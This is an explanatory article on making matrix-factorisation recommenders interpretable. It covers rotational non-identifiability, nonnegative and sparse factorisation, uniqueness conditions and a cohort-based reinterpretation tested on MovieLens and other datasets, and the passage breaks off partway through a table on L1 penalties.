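# Readable recommenders: matrix factorisation with constrained latent factors, compared with explaining opaque models afterwards

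## Matrix factorisation and why its factors are hard to read

A recommender system predicts which films, books, songs or other items a person will like. Many use collaborative filtering, which works from records of what large numbers of people rated, bought or watched, and needs no description of the items. Matrix factorisation is a standard way to do this. It learns a short list of numbers, called latent factors, for every user and every item, and combines a user's list with an item's list to predict a rating. The predictions are often good, but the numbers usually mean nothing to a person, so nobody can tell from them why the system recommended a particular film.

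Researchers have tried two broad ways to make recommendations easier to understand. One is to restrict the values of the latent factors during training, so that a person can follow the calculation behind a recommendation. The other is to leave the model unchanged and use a second method to explain its output afterwards. Comparing the two is easier once we know where ordinary matrix factorisation becomes hard to follow.

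### Filling a table with gaps

The data form a rating matrix R, with users as rows and items as columns. The small invented example below has ratings from 1 to 5 stars and three missing entries.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | ? | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 | ? |
| Cleo | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dan | 3 | ? | 2 | 4 |

Matrix factorisation assumes that a few underlying tastes account for the whole table. User u gets a vector $p_u$ and item i gets a vector $q_i$, each with K entries, and the predicted rating is their dot product:

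$$\hat r_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$$

K, the number of latent factors, is the rank of the model. With K = 2, the following vectors reproduce all thirteen known ratings exactly:

- Users: Ana (2, 1), Ben (1, 2), Cleo (1, 1), Dan (1.5, 0.5)
- Films: Film 1 (2, 0), Film 2 (0, 2), Film 3 (1, 1), Film 4 (3, −1)

Ana's missing rating for Film 3 is calculated as 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. The same calculation gives 1 for Ben on Film 4 and 1 for Dan on Film 2. No other rank-2 table agrees with the thirteen known ratings, so in this toy case they fully determine the missing ones, but only because of the assumption about K. Lu (2023) points out in *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* that without some assumed structure, the known ratings carry no information about the missing ones, and infinitely many completions are possible.

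Real ratings never fit a small K exactly, so training looks for the vectors with the smallest total error. The usual objective is the one that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out:

$$\min_{p,\,q} \sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa} \Big[ (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda \big( \lVert p_u \rVert^2 + \lVert q_i \rVert^2 \big) \Big]$$

Here κ is the set of user–item pairs with a known rating, so training ignores missing ratings. The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large values, with weight λ. Without the penalty, a model with dozens of factors per user can fit a user's few ratings almost perfectly, including random noise, and then predict new ones poorly. Practitioners normally choose λ by testing several values on ratings held back from training.

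There are two common ways to minimise this. Stochastic gradient descent starts from random vectors and takes one known rating at a time. It computes the error $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i$ and then makes a small correction of size γ:

$$p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\, q_i - \lambda\, p_u), \qquad q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\, p_u - \lambda\, q_i)$$

Alternating least squares holds the item vectors fixed and solves for the user vectors, which is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. It then holds the user vectors fixed, solves for the item vectors, and repeats. Neither method guarantees the best overall solution, because the objective is not convex in both sets of vectors at once.

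Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with particular tastes. Some people are generous raters and some films are popular with nearly everyone. Koren and colleagues therefore add an overall average μ, a user bias $b_u$ and an item bias $b_i$:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

Their example is a critical viewer called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 above average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average, so the first estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. That part of the score is easy to explain to Joe, but the remaining term, $p_u \cdot q_i$, is hard to explain.

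Star ratings are explicit feedback. Many services have only implicit feedback, meaning records of what people bought, clicked or watched, with no stated dislikes. In these records, a missing entry might mean that the user dislikes the item or has never heard of it. For such data, Koren and colleagues replace the rating with a yes-or-no preference and multiply each squared error by a confidence weight, which could grow with, for example, how long a user watched a show.

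### The same predictions from different factors

It is tempting to read Ana's vector (2, 1) as "likes the first thing twice as much as the second". To see why this fails, stack the user vectors as rows of a matrix P and the item vectors as rows of a matrix Q, so that the predictions are $PQ^\top$. Now take any invertible K×K matrix A, replace P with $PA$, and replace Q with $Q(A^{-1})^\top$. The new predictions are

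$$(PA)\,\big(Q(A^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = P A A^{-1} Q^\top = P Q^\top$$

which are the old ones. The two models agree on every user and every item, including all the gaps, and no rating could ever tell them apart. The matrix A has K² free entries, as *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) notes, so a model with 50 factors leaves 2,500 numbers open.

Rotation is the simplest case. Ana's vector is p = (2, 1), Film 3's is q = (1, 1), and the score is 3. Turn both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees. Then p becomes about (2.12, −0.71) and q becomes about (1.41, 0), and the score is 2.12 × 1.41 + (−0.71) × 0, which is still 3. Film 4's vector turns from (3, −1) into about (1.41, −2.83), and Ana's score for it is still 5. What changes is the account of where each score came from:

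| Ana's score for | Version | Total | From factor 1 | From factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film 3 | original | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Film 3 | rotated | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Film 4 | original | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Film 4 | rotated | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The second factor contributes a third of Ana's score for Film 3 in the original version and nothing after the rotation. It counts against Film 4 in one version and in its favour in the other. Both versions fit equally well, and the choice of 45 degrees was arbitrary. Even the direction of a single factor is not fixed. *Distributed Bayesian Matrix Factorization with Limited Communication* (2017) observes that flipping the sign of one factor in both matrices leaves every prediction unchanged, so a factor's "high" and "low" ends can be swapped.

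The penalty on large values helps partly. It picks out one scale, because doubling one factor for all users and halving it for all items preserves the predictions but changes the penalty. However, it cannot distinguish between rotated versions, because a rotation changes no vector's length. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) make both points in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They also study a variant that penalises the size of the product $PQ^\top$ instead of each matrix separately, which leaves the scale of every factor free as well.

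This matters because engineers often compare two items by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and stretching the axes changes angles. In one extreme case, Steck and colleagues choose a scaling that makes the similarity between any two different items zero without changing the predictions. On simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three ordinary scalings gave very different results for which items were alike.

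Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to how the model is trained. If every item vector must have length one during training, the axes can no longer be rescaled freely, provided the items are varied enough. That seems right for measuring similarity, but it doesn't help a reader work out what factor 7 represents, because the vectors can still be rotated without changing their length. Bouhsine counts it as an advantage of the sphere that no direction on it is special.

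Latent factors can sometimes look meaningful, as they did when Koren and colleagues plotted films by the first two factors from the Netflix data. One axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror aimed at young men to serious drama and comedy with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to mainstream formula films. Rotating the plot does not change the distance between any two films, so the clusters are a finding about the data, but the names of the axes depend on the plot's orientation. The plot also shows only two factors, while such models commonly have 20 to 100, and Koren and colleagues say that some of the dimensions a model discovers may be completely uninterpretable.

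Statisticians have long dealt with this by choosing a rotation after fitting. Methods such as varimax search the equivalent versions of the factors for one with a simpler pattern, such as many entries near zero. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) recommends this step when interpreting each factor is the main concern. The result may well be easier to read, but the preference for simple patterns comes from the analyst, since every version fits the ratings equally well.

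A fitted model can also be unstable in a way that rotation doesn't explain. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained three common kinds of matrix factorisation ten times each on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting values. The recommendations differed between runs, whereas a rotation would have left them unchanged. They measured the overlap between top-10 lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. On three of five datasets the overlap was 0.5 or lower for all three methods. The lowest overlap, on a set of book ratings, was 0.05, or roughly one shared book in ten. They attribute the instability to unpopular items, which get few updates during training and so stay close to their starting values. An explanation built on the factors of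 one training run might therefore not hold for the next.

The second obstacle to reading the factors is that negative terms cancel positive ones. Ana's score of 5 for Film 4 was 6 − 1, which is easy to follow with two factors. With 50, a middling score can be the sum of a dozen large positive terms and a dozen large negative ones, and no short list of reasons adds up to it. Two negative entries also multiply to give a positive term. In the rotated version, the second factor adds 2 stars to Film 4 because Ana and the film are both negative on it, which in words would be something like "you dislike this quality and the film has the opposite of it". Wenga, Fansi and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems*, give these mixed signs as the reason ordinary factors are hard to understand.

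### Constraints that give factors a meaning

A model is identifiable when the data determine its factors uniquely, apart from their order and possibly their scale. *Solving Non-identifiable Latent Feature Models* (2018) shows that, as long as no factor is redundant, any two factorisations with the same predictions differ by exactly one invertible matrix of the kind described above. A constraint therefore makes the model identifiable if the only matrices A that turn one permitted pair of P and Q into another are those that reorder or rescale the factors.

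Even identifiable factors can be hard to read. Stark (2015), in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*, notes that two different penalties can each produce a unique solution and still give different distances between the same two users. A good constraint also has to give each number a plain interpretation. The main candidates follow.

*Nonnegativity* requires every factor entry to be zero or greater, so contributions to a score cannot cancel each other. It also rules out the 45-degree rotation above, which gave Ana an entry of −0.71. However, nonnegative factors are fully unique only if the data meet further conditions.

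*Sparsity* means that most entries are zero or nearly zero, so only a few factors contribute to any one score. Limiting the number of nonzero entries directly makes the optimisation very hard, so the usual substitute, which Lu describes, is a penalty on the sum of the entries' absolute values.

*Bounds* keep entries within a fixed range. If the range for item entries is 1 to 5, each entry can look like a star rating.

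The *simplex constraint* makes a user's entries nonnegative and has them sum to one, so they can be read as shares. *From latent factors to language* (2025) uses a model that combines this constraint with bounds. For a user with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and a film with entries of 5 and 2, the score is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, a weighted average of the ratings that two imaginary users would give.

*Ties to named features* fix a factor's meaning in advance by linking it to a known attribute, such as a genre or tag. The extreme version involves no learning. For the Music Genome Project, which Koren and colleagues describe, trained analysts scored each song by hand on hundreds of musical characteristics.

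An unconstrained factorisation, by contrast, allows any values, positive or negative. Its arithmetic is no more complicated than that of the constrained models. But a model is interpretable by design only if a person can follow its own calculation without a second model to explain it, and that requires quantities that stand for something as well as simple arithmetic.

The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's predictions after training. In *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017) train a "shadow model" that estimates each film's latent factors from readable facts such as genre and director. They replace the real factors with these estimates, then measure which facts most affect the predicted rating. They use the shadow model only to explain the original model, not to make recommendations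 to users.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the calculation that produced the recommendation. Datta and colleagues check it by comparing the shadow model's ratings with the original's, and the estimated factors with the real ones. The second check matters because two models can produce the same rating in different ways. Critics of post-hoc explanation think that such explanations never match the original calculation completely. With a model that is interpretable by design, the calculation itself can be the explanation, provided that whoever writes it up for the user doesn't distort it.

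### Measuring accuracy

Constraints that make a model readable may also make it less accurate. Researchers measure accuracy by hiding some of the known ratings, training the model on the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden ratings.

Two measures apply to predicted ratings, and for both lower is better. For a set T of hidden ratings, the mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are

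$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,i)\in T} |\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui}|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,i)\in T} (\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui})^2}$$

RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does. Four errors of one star each give 1 on both measures, while three perfect predictions and one error of four stars give an MAE of 1 and an RMSE of 2. Some researchers, including Wenga and colleagues, compute the error for each user first and then average over users. This gives someone with ten ratings the same weight as someone with a thousand, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

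Most services show a short list of recommendations without predicted ratings, so the order of the items is what matters. Recall@M is the share of the user's chosen items hidden from training that appear in the top M recommendations. Precision@M is the share of those M recommendations that the user chose. If four of the films a user chose are hidden from training and two of them appear in a list of five, recall@5 is 2/4 and precision@5 is 2/5.

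Unlike those two measures, MAP@M, or mean average precision, depends on where the correct films are in the list. At each position that holds a correct film, it takes the precision of the list down to that point. It then adds these values up, divides by the number of films the list could have got right, and averages the result over users. With the two correct films in positions 1 and 4, the example scores (1/1 + 2/4)/4, or about 0.38. With the same films in positions 4 and 5, it scores about 0.16. Higher is better for all of these ranking measures.

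A model can do well on one task and badly on the other. If every prediction for Ana is exactly one star too high, her RMSE is poor but her ranking is perfect. The average μ and the user bias $b_u$ add the same amount to a user's predicted rating for every film, so they can lower the rating error a good deal without directly changing the order of anyone's list. Rating error also covers only the items that people chose to rate, which are a small and unrepresentative part of the catalogue. With implicit feedback there are no star ratings to predict, so researchers use the ranking measures.

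This research often uses two collections of film ratings. GroupLens, a research laboratory at the University of Minnesota, publishes the MovieLens datasets in several sizes. Netflix released its dataset in 2006 for a public contest, the Netflix Prize. The sizes below are rounded, and the last column gives the share of user-film pairs that have a rating.

| Dataset | Ratings | Users | Films | Share filled |
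|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 5.9% |
| MovieLens 1M | 1 million | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4.2% |
| MovieLens 20M | 20 million | 138,000 | 27,000 | 0.5% |
| Netflix | 100 million | 500,000 | 17,000 | 1.2% |

The contest also helps in judging the size of differences in RMSE. Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to cut its own system's RMSE by 10 percent, from 0.9514 to 0.8563, on about 3 million hidden ratings. That is an improvement of less than a tenth of a star, but no team had achieved it when Koren and colleagues wrote in 2009, nearly three years into the contest.

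## Nonnegative factorisation of ratings

Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) is ordinary matrix factorisation with the nonnegativity constraint on both the user and item vectors. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron, 2022) credits Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung with popularising the method in 1999. It describes NMF's main advantage as splitting data into parts that are easy to interpret, but this is only partly true for ratings.

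### Multiplicative updates

In a follow-up paper, Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, set out two versions of the training problem. The simpler one minimises squared error:

$$\min_{P \ge 0,\; Q \ge 0} \; \sum_{u,i} (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2$$

Their algorithm starts from positive numbers and multiplies each entry by a ratio:

$$p_{uk} \leftarrow p_{uk}\, \frac{\sum_i r_{ui}\, q_{ik}}{\sum_i \hat r_{ui}\, q_{ik}}, \qquad q_{ik} \leftarrow q_{ik}\, \frac{\sum_u r_{ui}\, p_{uk}}{\sum_u \hat r_{ui}\, p_{uk}}$$

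The numerator and denominator of each ratio are the same except that the numerator uses the real ratings and the denominator uses the model's current predictions. If the predictions are too low on items with large entries for factor k, the ratio is above one and the user's entry grows. If they are too high, the entry shrinks. Everything in the ratio is nonnegative, so no entry can become negative. An entry that reaches zero stays there. Lee and Seung wrote the sums for a complete table, but with ratings the sums include only the known ones.

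The rule is gradient descent with a step size that depends on the entry being updated. An ordinary gradient step on $p_{uk}$ would add $\eta\,(\sum_i r_{ui} q_{ik} - \sum_i \hat r_{ui} q_{ik})$, which could push the entry below zero. If we choose $\eta = p_{uk} / \sum_i \hat r_{ui} q_{ik}$, the subtracted term equals $p_{uk}$ and cancels the current value, so the update multiplies $p_{uk}$ by the ratio $\sum_i r_{ui} q_{ik} / \sum_i \hat r_{ui} q_{ik}$.

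Take Ana from the invented table, and suppose the film vectors stay at (3, 2) for Film 1, (1, 4) for Film 2 and (4, 1) for Film 4. She rated these films 4, 2 and 5. Her vector starts at (1, 1), which predicts 5 for all three. The ratio for factor 1 is

$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 + 5 \times 4}{5 \times 3 + 5 \times 1 + 5 \times 4} = \frac{34}{40} = 0.85$$

and for factor 2 it is 21/35 = 0.6. Her new vector, (0.85, 0.6), predicts 3.75, 3.25 and 4, and the total squared error falls from 10 to about 2.6. Further updates take her towards (1.2, 0.2), which reproduces all three ratings.

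Lee and Seung prove that these steps never increase the error, which isn't obvious because the steps are not small. They construct a simpler curve that lies on or above the error everywhere and touches it at the current value, and show that the update moves to the curve's lowest point. The error there cannot be higher than before. The result may still be only a local optimum, as with ordinary matrix factorisation, so different random starts can lead to different factors.

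The second version of the problem replaces squared error with a divergence:

$$D = \sum_{u,i} \Big( r_{ui} \log \frac{r_{ui}}{\hat r_{ui}} - r_{ui} + \hat r_{ui} \Big)$$

It has similar multiplicative updates and suits count data, such as the number of times a word appears in a document. It also connects NMF to topic models, which come up below.

### From parts of faces to communities of users

The best-known demonstration of NMF used 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, and 49 factors. Each factor is a small image, and many looked like versions of a mouth, a nose or another part of a face. The model rebuilds each photograph by adding some of these images together. Principal component analysis, a related method that allows negative values, produced distorted whole faces from the same photographs, and had to both add and subtract these faces to rebuild each photograph.

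A second demonstration used word counts from 30,991 encyclopaedia articles. The factorisation represented the article on the US Constitution largely as the sum of one factor containing "supreme" and "court" and another containing "president" and "congress". The method won't necessarily find readable parts in every kind of data. Photographs of objects from very different angles, for instance, probably need a more complex model.

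Zhang, Wang, Ford and Makedon applied NMF to ratings in 2006. *An Interpretable Model for Collaborative Filtering Using an Extended Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Wilhelm, Mohr and Michiels, 2021) describes their interpretation, in which a user is an additive mixture of communities. Each factor stands for a community, an item's entry for that factor shows how strongly the community favours the item, and a user's entry shows how much the user shares the community's taste.

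The invented table has an exact factorisation of this kind with K = 2:

- Users: Ana (1.2, 0.2), Ben (0, 1), Cleo (0.4, 0.4), Dan (1, 0)
- Films: Film 1 (3, 2), Film 2 (1, 4), Film 3 (2, 3), Film 4 (4, 1)

Dan belongs only to community 1 and Ben only to community 2, so the two entries for each film are simply Dan's and Ben's ratings of it. Ana is mostly like Dan, with a little of Ben:

| Ana's score for | Total | From community 1 | From community 2 |
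|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Film 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Film 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Film 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

This is much easier to explain than 6 − 1. Film 4 scores highly for Ana because she is like Dan, and people like him love it.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Most of Ana's score for Film 2 comes from community 1, although that community gives the film one star. Because the scale starts at 1, even a strong dislike adds to the score, so the largest contribution isn't necessarily a reason to watch the film.

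The user entries are also not shares, since Ana's add up to 1.4 and Cleo's to 0.8. Cleo's total is low because she gives every film two stars and the model has no separate term for harsh rating. Rescaling a factor would change the entries but not the contributions in the table.

### When the split is unique

Other nonnegative factorisations give the same predictions but different contributions from each community. For example, we can subtract a quarter of each film's entry on factor 2 from its entry on factor 1, and add a quarter of each user's entry on factor 1 to their entry on factor 2. All predictions stay the same, and no entry in the model is negative. Film 3 becomes (1.25, 3) and Ana becomes (1.2, 0.5). Her score for Film 3 is still 3, but each community now contributes half of it, whereas community 1 contributed four fifths before.

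Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use this manoeuvre to prove a general condition. For a small positive number ε, let

$$q_{i1} \leftarrow q_{i1} - \varepsilon\, q_{i2}, \qquad p_{u2} \leftarrow p_{u2} + \varepsilon\, p_{u1}$$

The two changes cancel in every score. If every film with a nonzero entry on factor 2 also has one on factor 1, a small enough ε keeps all entries nonnegative, and the result is a different factorisation. The same argument applies with users and films exchanged. The factors can therefore be unique, apart from order and scale, only if no factor's nonzero entries all lie within another's. This must hold for the films and for the users separately. A factor with no zeros violates the condition, because every other factor's nonzero entries lie within its own.

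With two factors, this condition is both necessary and sufficient, and it requires each factor to have at least one user and at least one film that belong to it alone. But a user who belongs only to factor 1 has a predicted rating of zero for a film that belongs only to factor 2. Ratings from 1 to 5 contain no zeros, so an exact two-factor NMF of such ratings is never unique.

Relabelling the scale from 0 to 4 can change this. Take the invented table with its gaps filled in, and subtract 1 from every rating. An exact factorisation is now:

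- Users: Ana (1.33, 0.33), Ben (0, 1), Cleo (0.33, 0.33), Dan (1, 0)
- Films: Film 1 (2, 1), Film 2 (0, 3), Film 3 (1, 2), Film 4 (3, 0)

Film 4 belongs to factor 1 alone and Film 2 to factor 2 alone, so these factors are unique. Two factors are still enough because Cleo gives every film the same rating, but in general, subtracting a constant can make an extra factor necessary. The relabelling changed Ana's entries but added no information about her.

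Vu Thanh and colleagues observe that such a shift does not change what the ratings mean but typically changes the NMF solution considerably. They prefer the 0-to-4 version for NMF because a sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so a zero rating forces zeros in the factors. These zeros help make the solution unique, but the explanation then depends on a choice of labels that an engineer might make without much thought.

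With three or more factors, a table without zeros can still come from factors that contain them. For example, a user (1, 3, 0) and a film (1, 0, 3) each have a zero, yet their score is 1. However, a 1-to-5 scale does not force those zeros to appear. If every item entry must be a rating from 1 to 5, as in the bounded model that Vu Thanh and colleagues propose, none can be zero, and ordinary NMF cannot single out those factors.

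With three factors, the rule about nonzero entries also no longer guarantees a unique factorisation. Vu Thanh and colleagues give a 6×6 table with two three-factor nonnegative factorisations, and no reordering or rescaling of the factors turns one into the other. In both, every factor has two zeros in its user entries and two in its item entries, and no factor is nonzero everywhere that another is. Uniqueness therefore also depends on where the zeros are.

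Some known conditions guarantee that the factorisation is unique. One is separability, which requires, for every factor, a user who has only that factor and an item that has only that factor. Gillis and Rajkó call this rather strong and say that most datasets don't satisfy it for both users and items. A weaker condition requires both the user vectors and the item vectors to be "sufficiently scattered". Roughly, each set must spread out widely enough that the cone it spans reaches every face of the region where all entries are nonnegative. The 2018 overview *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* gives the intuition that, when the vectors reach those faces, any invertible matrix that actually mixes the factors makes some entry negative.

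The scattered condition was still among the most relaxed known when *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) reviewed the subject. In a model with K factors, it requires each factor to be zero for at least K − 1 users and K − 1 items, so with 50 factors each needs zeros for at least 49 users and 49 items. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in all cases. Vu Thanh and colleagues think it unlikely that both the user and item sides satisfy it in practice, and they name recommender systems among the applications where one side usually has too few zeros.

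All these results also assume complete tables that the model fits exactly. Real rating tables are mostly empty, and the model fits them only approximately, so the theorems give no guarantee even when the model's zeros are in the right places. Some factors may still be unique when others are not. Chemists, who use NMF to separate the substances in a mixture, have studied this for some time, and Gillis and Rajkó provide an algorithm that checks for it.

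### Making any model nonnegative

Wilhelm and colleagues show that any unconstrained model with K factors can be rewritten with 2K nonnegative factors and still rank the items in the same order for every user. This raises a different doubt about whether nonnegativity makes factors readable.

To do this, split each user entry into a positive and a negative part. Let $p^+_{uk}$ equal $p_{uk}$ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and let $p^-_{uk}$ equal $-p_{uk}$ if $p_{uk}$ is negative and zero otherwise. Then, for each factor k, let $s_k$ be the largest value of $|q_{ik}|$ over all items. The new vectors, each with 2K entries, are

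$$p'_u = [\,p^+_u,\; p^-_u\,], \qquad q'_i = [\,q_i + s,\; -q_i + s\,]$$

No entry is negative, because $s_k$ is at least as large as any item's entry on factor k. The new score is

$$p'_u \cdot q'_i = \sum_k (p^+_{uk} - p^-_{uk})\, q_{ik} + \sum_k (p^+_{uk} + p^-_{uk})\, s_k = p_u \cdot q_i + \sum_k |p_{uk}|\, s_k$$

The last sum depends on the user but not on the item, so it raises all of a user's scores by the same amount and doesn't change the order of the items. If the model has item biases $b_i$, adding the largest $|b_i|$ to each makes them nonnegative too.

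Suppose K = 1, a user's entry is −2, and two items have entries 3 and −1. The original scores are −6 and 2. With a shift s of 3, the user's entry becomes (0, 2) and the items' entries become (6, 0) and (2, 4). The new scores are 0 and 8. Both have risen by 6, so the second item still ranks first.

As printed, the lemma defines the shift with one number per item, the largest entry among that item's factors. The indices appear to be swapped, because this definition can change the order of the items. For a user (1, 0) and items (1, 0) and (0, 5), the original scores are 1 and 0. Shifting the two items by 1 and 5 gives scores of 2 and 5, which reverses the order. Using one shift per factor, shared by all items, gives 2 and 1, which preserves it.

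The rewritten model satisfies the nonnegativity constraint, but it is hardly easier to read than the original. A factor that meant nothing has become two factors, one for users who were high on it and one for users who were low. The original model can also be rotated before it is rewritten, and each rotation produces another nonnegative model with the same rankings.

The new factors are also not unique in the sense of the last section. An item has a zero on one of the new factors only if its original entry was the largest in absolute value for that factor, so most items have no zeros. Nonnegativity is a real restriction only when K is too small for each end of every scale to have its own factor.

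### Cohorts, popularity and conformity

Wilhelm and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion. They use the lemma as a first step towards turning an unconstrained model into one whose quantities have ordinary names. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that treats a text document as a mixture of topics, each of which gives every word a probability. For recommendations, users replace documents, items replace words, and cohorts of users replace topics. To generate one of a user's choices, the model picks a cohort according to the user's share in each, then picks an item according to that cohort's preferences.

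Geiger and Park (2024) show in *On the Connection Between Non-negative Matrix Factorization and Latent Dirichlet Allocation* that NMF with the divergence objective is equivalent to LDA if the columns of both matrices sum to one and the columns of one matrix have a Dirichlet prior. A Dirichlet prior is a standard probability distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one.

Plain LDA performs poorly as a recommender, which Wilhelm and colleagues put down to two omissions. It has no measure of an item's overall popularity, and no way for some users to follow popularity more than others do. Their extended model, LDAext, adds both. Write $\theta_{uk}$ for user u's share in cohort k and $\phi_{ki}$ for the probability that cohort k gives to item i. Let $\delta_i$ be the item's popularity and $c_u$ the user's conformity. The probability that user u picks item i is then

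$$\frac{\sum_k \theta_{uk}\, \phi_{ki} + c_u\, \delta_i}{1 + c_u}$$

The shares sum to one for each user, the preferences sum to one for each cohort, and the popularities sum to one over all items. A user with zero conformity chooses entirely by cohort preferences, while a user with very high conformity chooses mostly popular items.

Every quantity comes from the nonnegative version of an ordinary factorisation. The cohort's preferences are a factor's item entries divided by their total, $m_k = \sum_i q_{ik}$. The user's share is $m_k p_{uk}$, where $p_{uk}$ is the user's entry on that factor, divided by the sum of these products over all factors. The popularities are the item biases divided by their total, and conformity is that total divided by $\sum_k m_k p_{uk}$. With these substitutions, the probability above equals the factorisation's score divided by a number that depends only on the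 user, so the ranking is again the same.

The conversion happens after training, like a post-hoc explanation, but it is exact. An explanation in terms of cohorts, popularity and conformity would therefore be completely faithful to the ranking. It still has to be shown that those names accurately describe the factors they label.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested this on MovieLens 1M and on collections of book ratings (Goodbooks) and Amazon product ratings. They treated every rating as a choice, held back ten items per user, and trained an unconstrained model to put items in the right order, with 64 factors for MovieLens and 256 for the others. They repeated the training with five random seeds and ran four tests of plausibility:

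- *Cohorts.* Does the cohort in which a user has the largest share give higher probabilities to the user's items than a cohort in which the user has no share?
- *Popularity.* Does an item's popularity in the model match the number of users who chose it?
- *Conformity.* Do users with higher conformity choose items that the model rates as more popular?
- *Preferences.* Does a user have more items in common with a "good twin", whose shares overlap most with the user's own, than with a "bad twin", whose shares overlap least, or with a random user?

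The results for the cohort and preference tests are Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The other results are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Test | MovieLens 1M | Amazon | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts, training items (d) | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Cohorts, held-back items (d) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
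| Popularity (correlation) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Conformity (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.002 |
| Good against bad twin, held-back items (d) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Good against random twin, held-back items (d) | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The results support the name "popularity" reasonably well on all three datasets, but "conformity" fits the film data and has almost no support elsewhere. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that popularity plays a negligible part in the Goodbooks model, where the median conformity is 0.003, compared with 0.016 for MovieLens. They also report p-values below one in a million for every result, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of −0.002 among 53,425 users.

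The twin test gives the strongest results, with even larger effects on training items (1.17 to 2.88). But two users with nearly the same vector in the original model will have similar shares after the conversion, and they would even if someone had rotated the factors first. A good result therefore shows that users with similar shares make similar choices, but not that any particular cohort corresponds to a recognisable group of people.

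The cohort test comes closest to that question, and its effects on held-back items are tiny. Wilhelm and colleagues attribute this to users belonging to many cohorts. The lemma makes such broad membership almost inevitable, because it splits each original factor into a pair of cohorts, and a user whose entry for that factor was not exactly zero has a share in one of the two. A MovieLens user therefore has shares in about 64 of the 128 cohorts, and an Amazon user in about 256 of 512. No people judged the cohorts in these tests, although the researchers say they would like to work with domain experts to see whether the parameters offer new insights.

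Nonnegativity guarantees that the factors' contributions can only add to a score, which makes each one easy to state. But an exact account of one Amazon recommendation would still list about 256 positive contributions and a popularity term. The contributions could also differ in another model that fits equally well. More zeros would shorten the list, and they are also necessary, though not sufficient, for the factors to be unique.

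## Sparse factors, where most entries are zero

Suppose a film scores 4 for Ana because three factors contribute 2.5, 1 and 0.5. She can check the sum and see that the film would score only 1.5 without the first factor. If a hundred nonnegative factors contribute 0.04 each, the total is the same, but removing one lowers it by only 0.04, and removing ten lowers it by only 0.4. This can happen in practice. Cortes (2018), in *Fast Non-Bayesian Poisson Factorization for Implicit-Feedback Recommendations*, trained nonnegative models on shopping and listening records and found that all of a user's entries could be nearly equal, with small differences that still produced a good ranking.

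Sparsity limits the number of terms in a score, because a factor contributes only if the user and the item both have a nonzero entry on it. If a film has five nonzero entries, its score for any user has at most five terms, even if K is 100 and the user has no zeros. Making only the users or only the items sparse can therefore be enough.

### How a penalty produces zeros

The usual penalty on large values adds up the squares of the entries. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values instead. To compare them, take a single entry x that would equal t if there were no penalty, and a penalty weight λ:

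$$\min_x\; (x-t)^2 + \lambda x^2 \;\Rightarrow\; x = \frac{t}{1+\lambda}$$

$$\min_x\; (x-t)^2 + \lambda |x| \;\Rightarrow\; x = \text{sign}(t)\,\max\!\big(0,\; |t| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)$$

The squared penalty divides t by a fixed number, so x is zero only if t was already zero. The L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of t and stops at zero. With λ = 1:

| Value without a penalty | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 |
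|---|---|---|---|
| With the squared penalty | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
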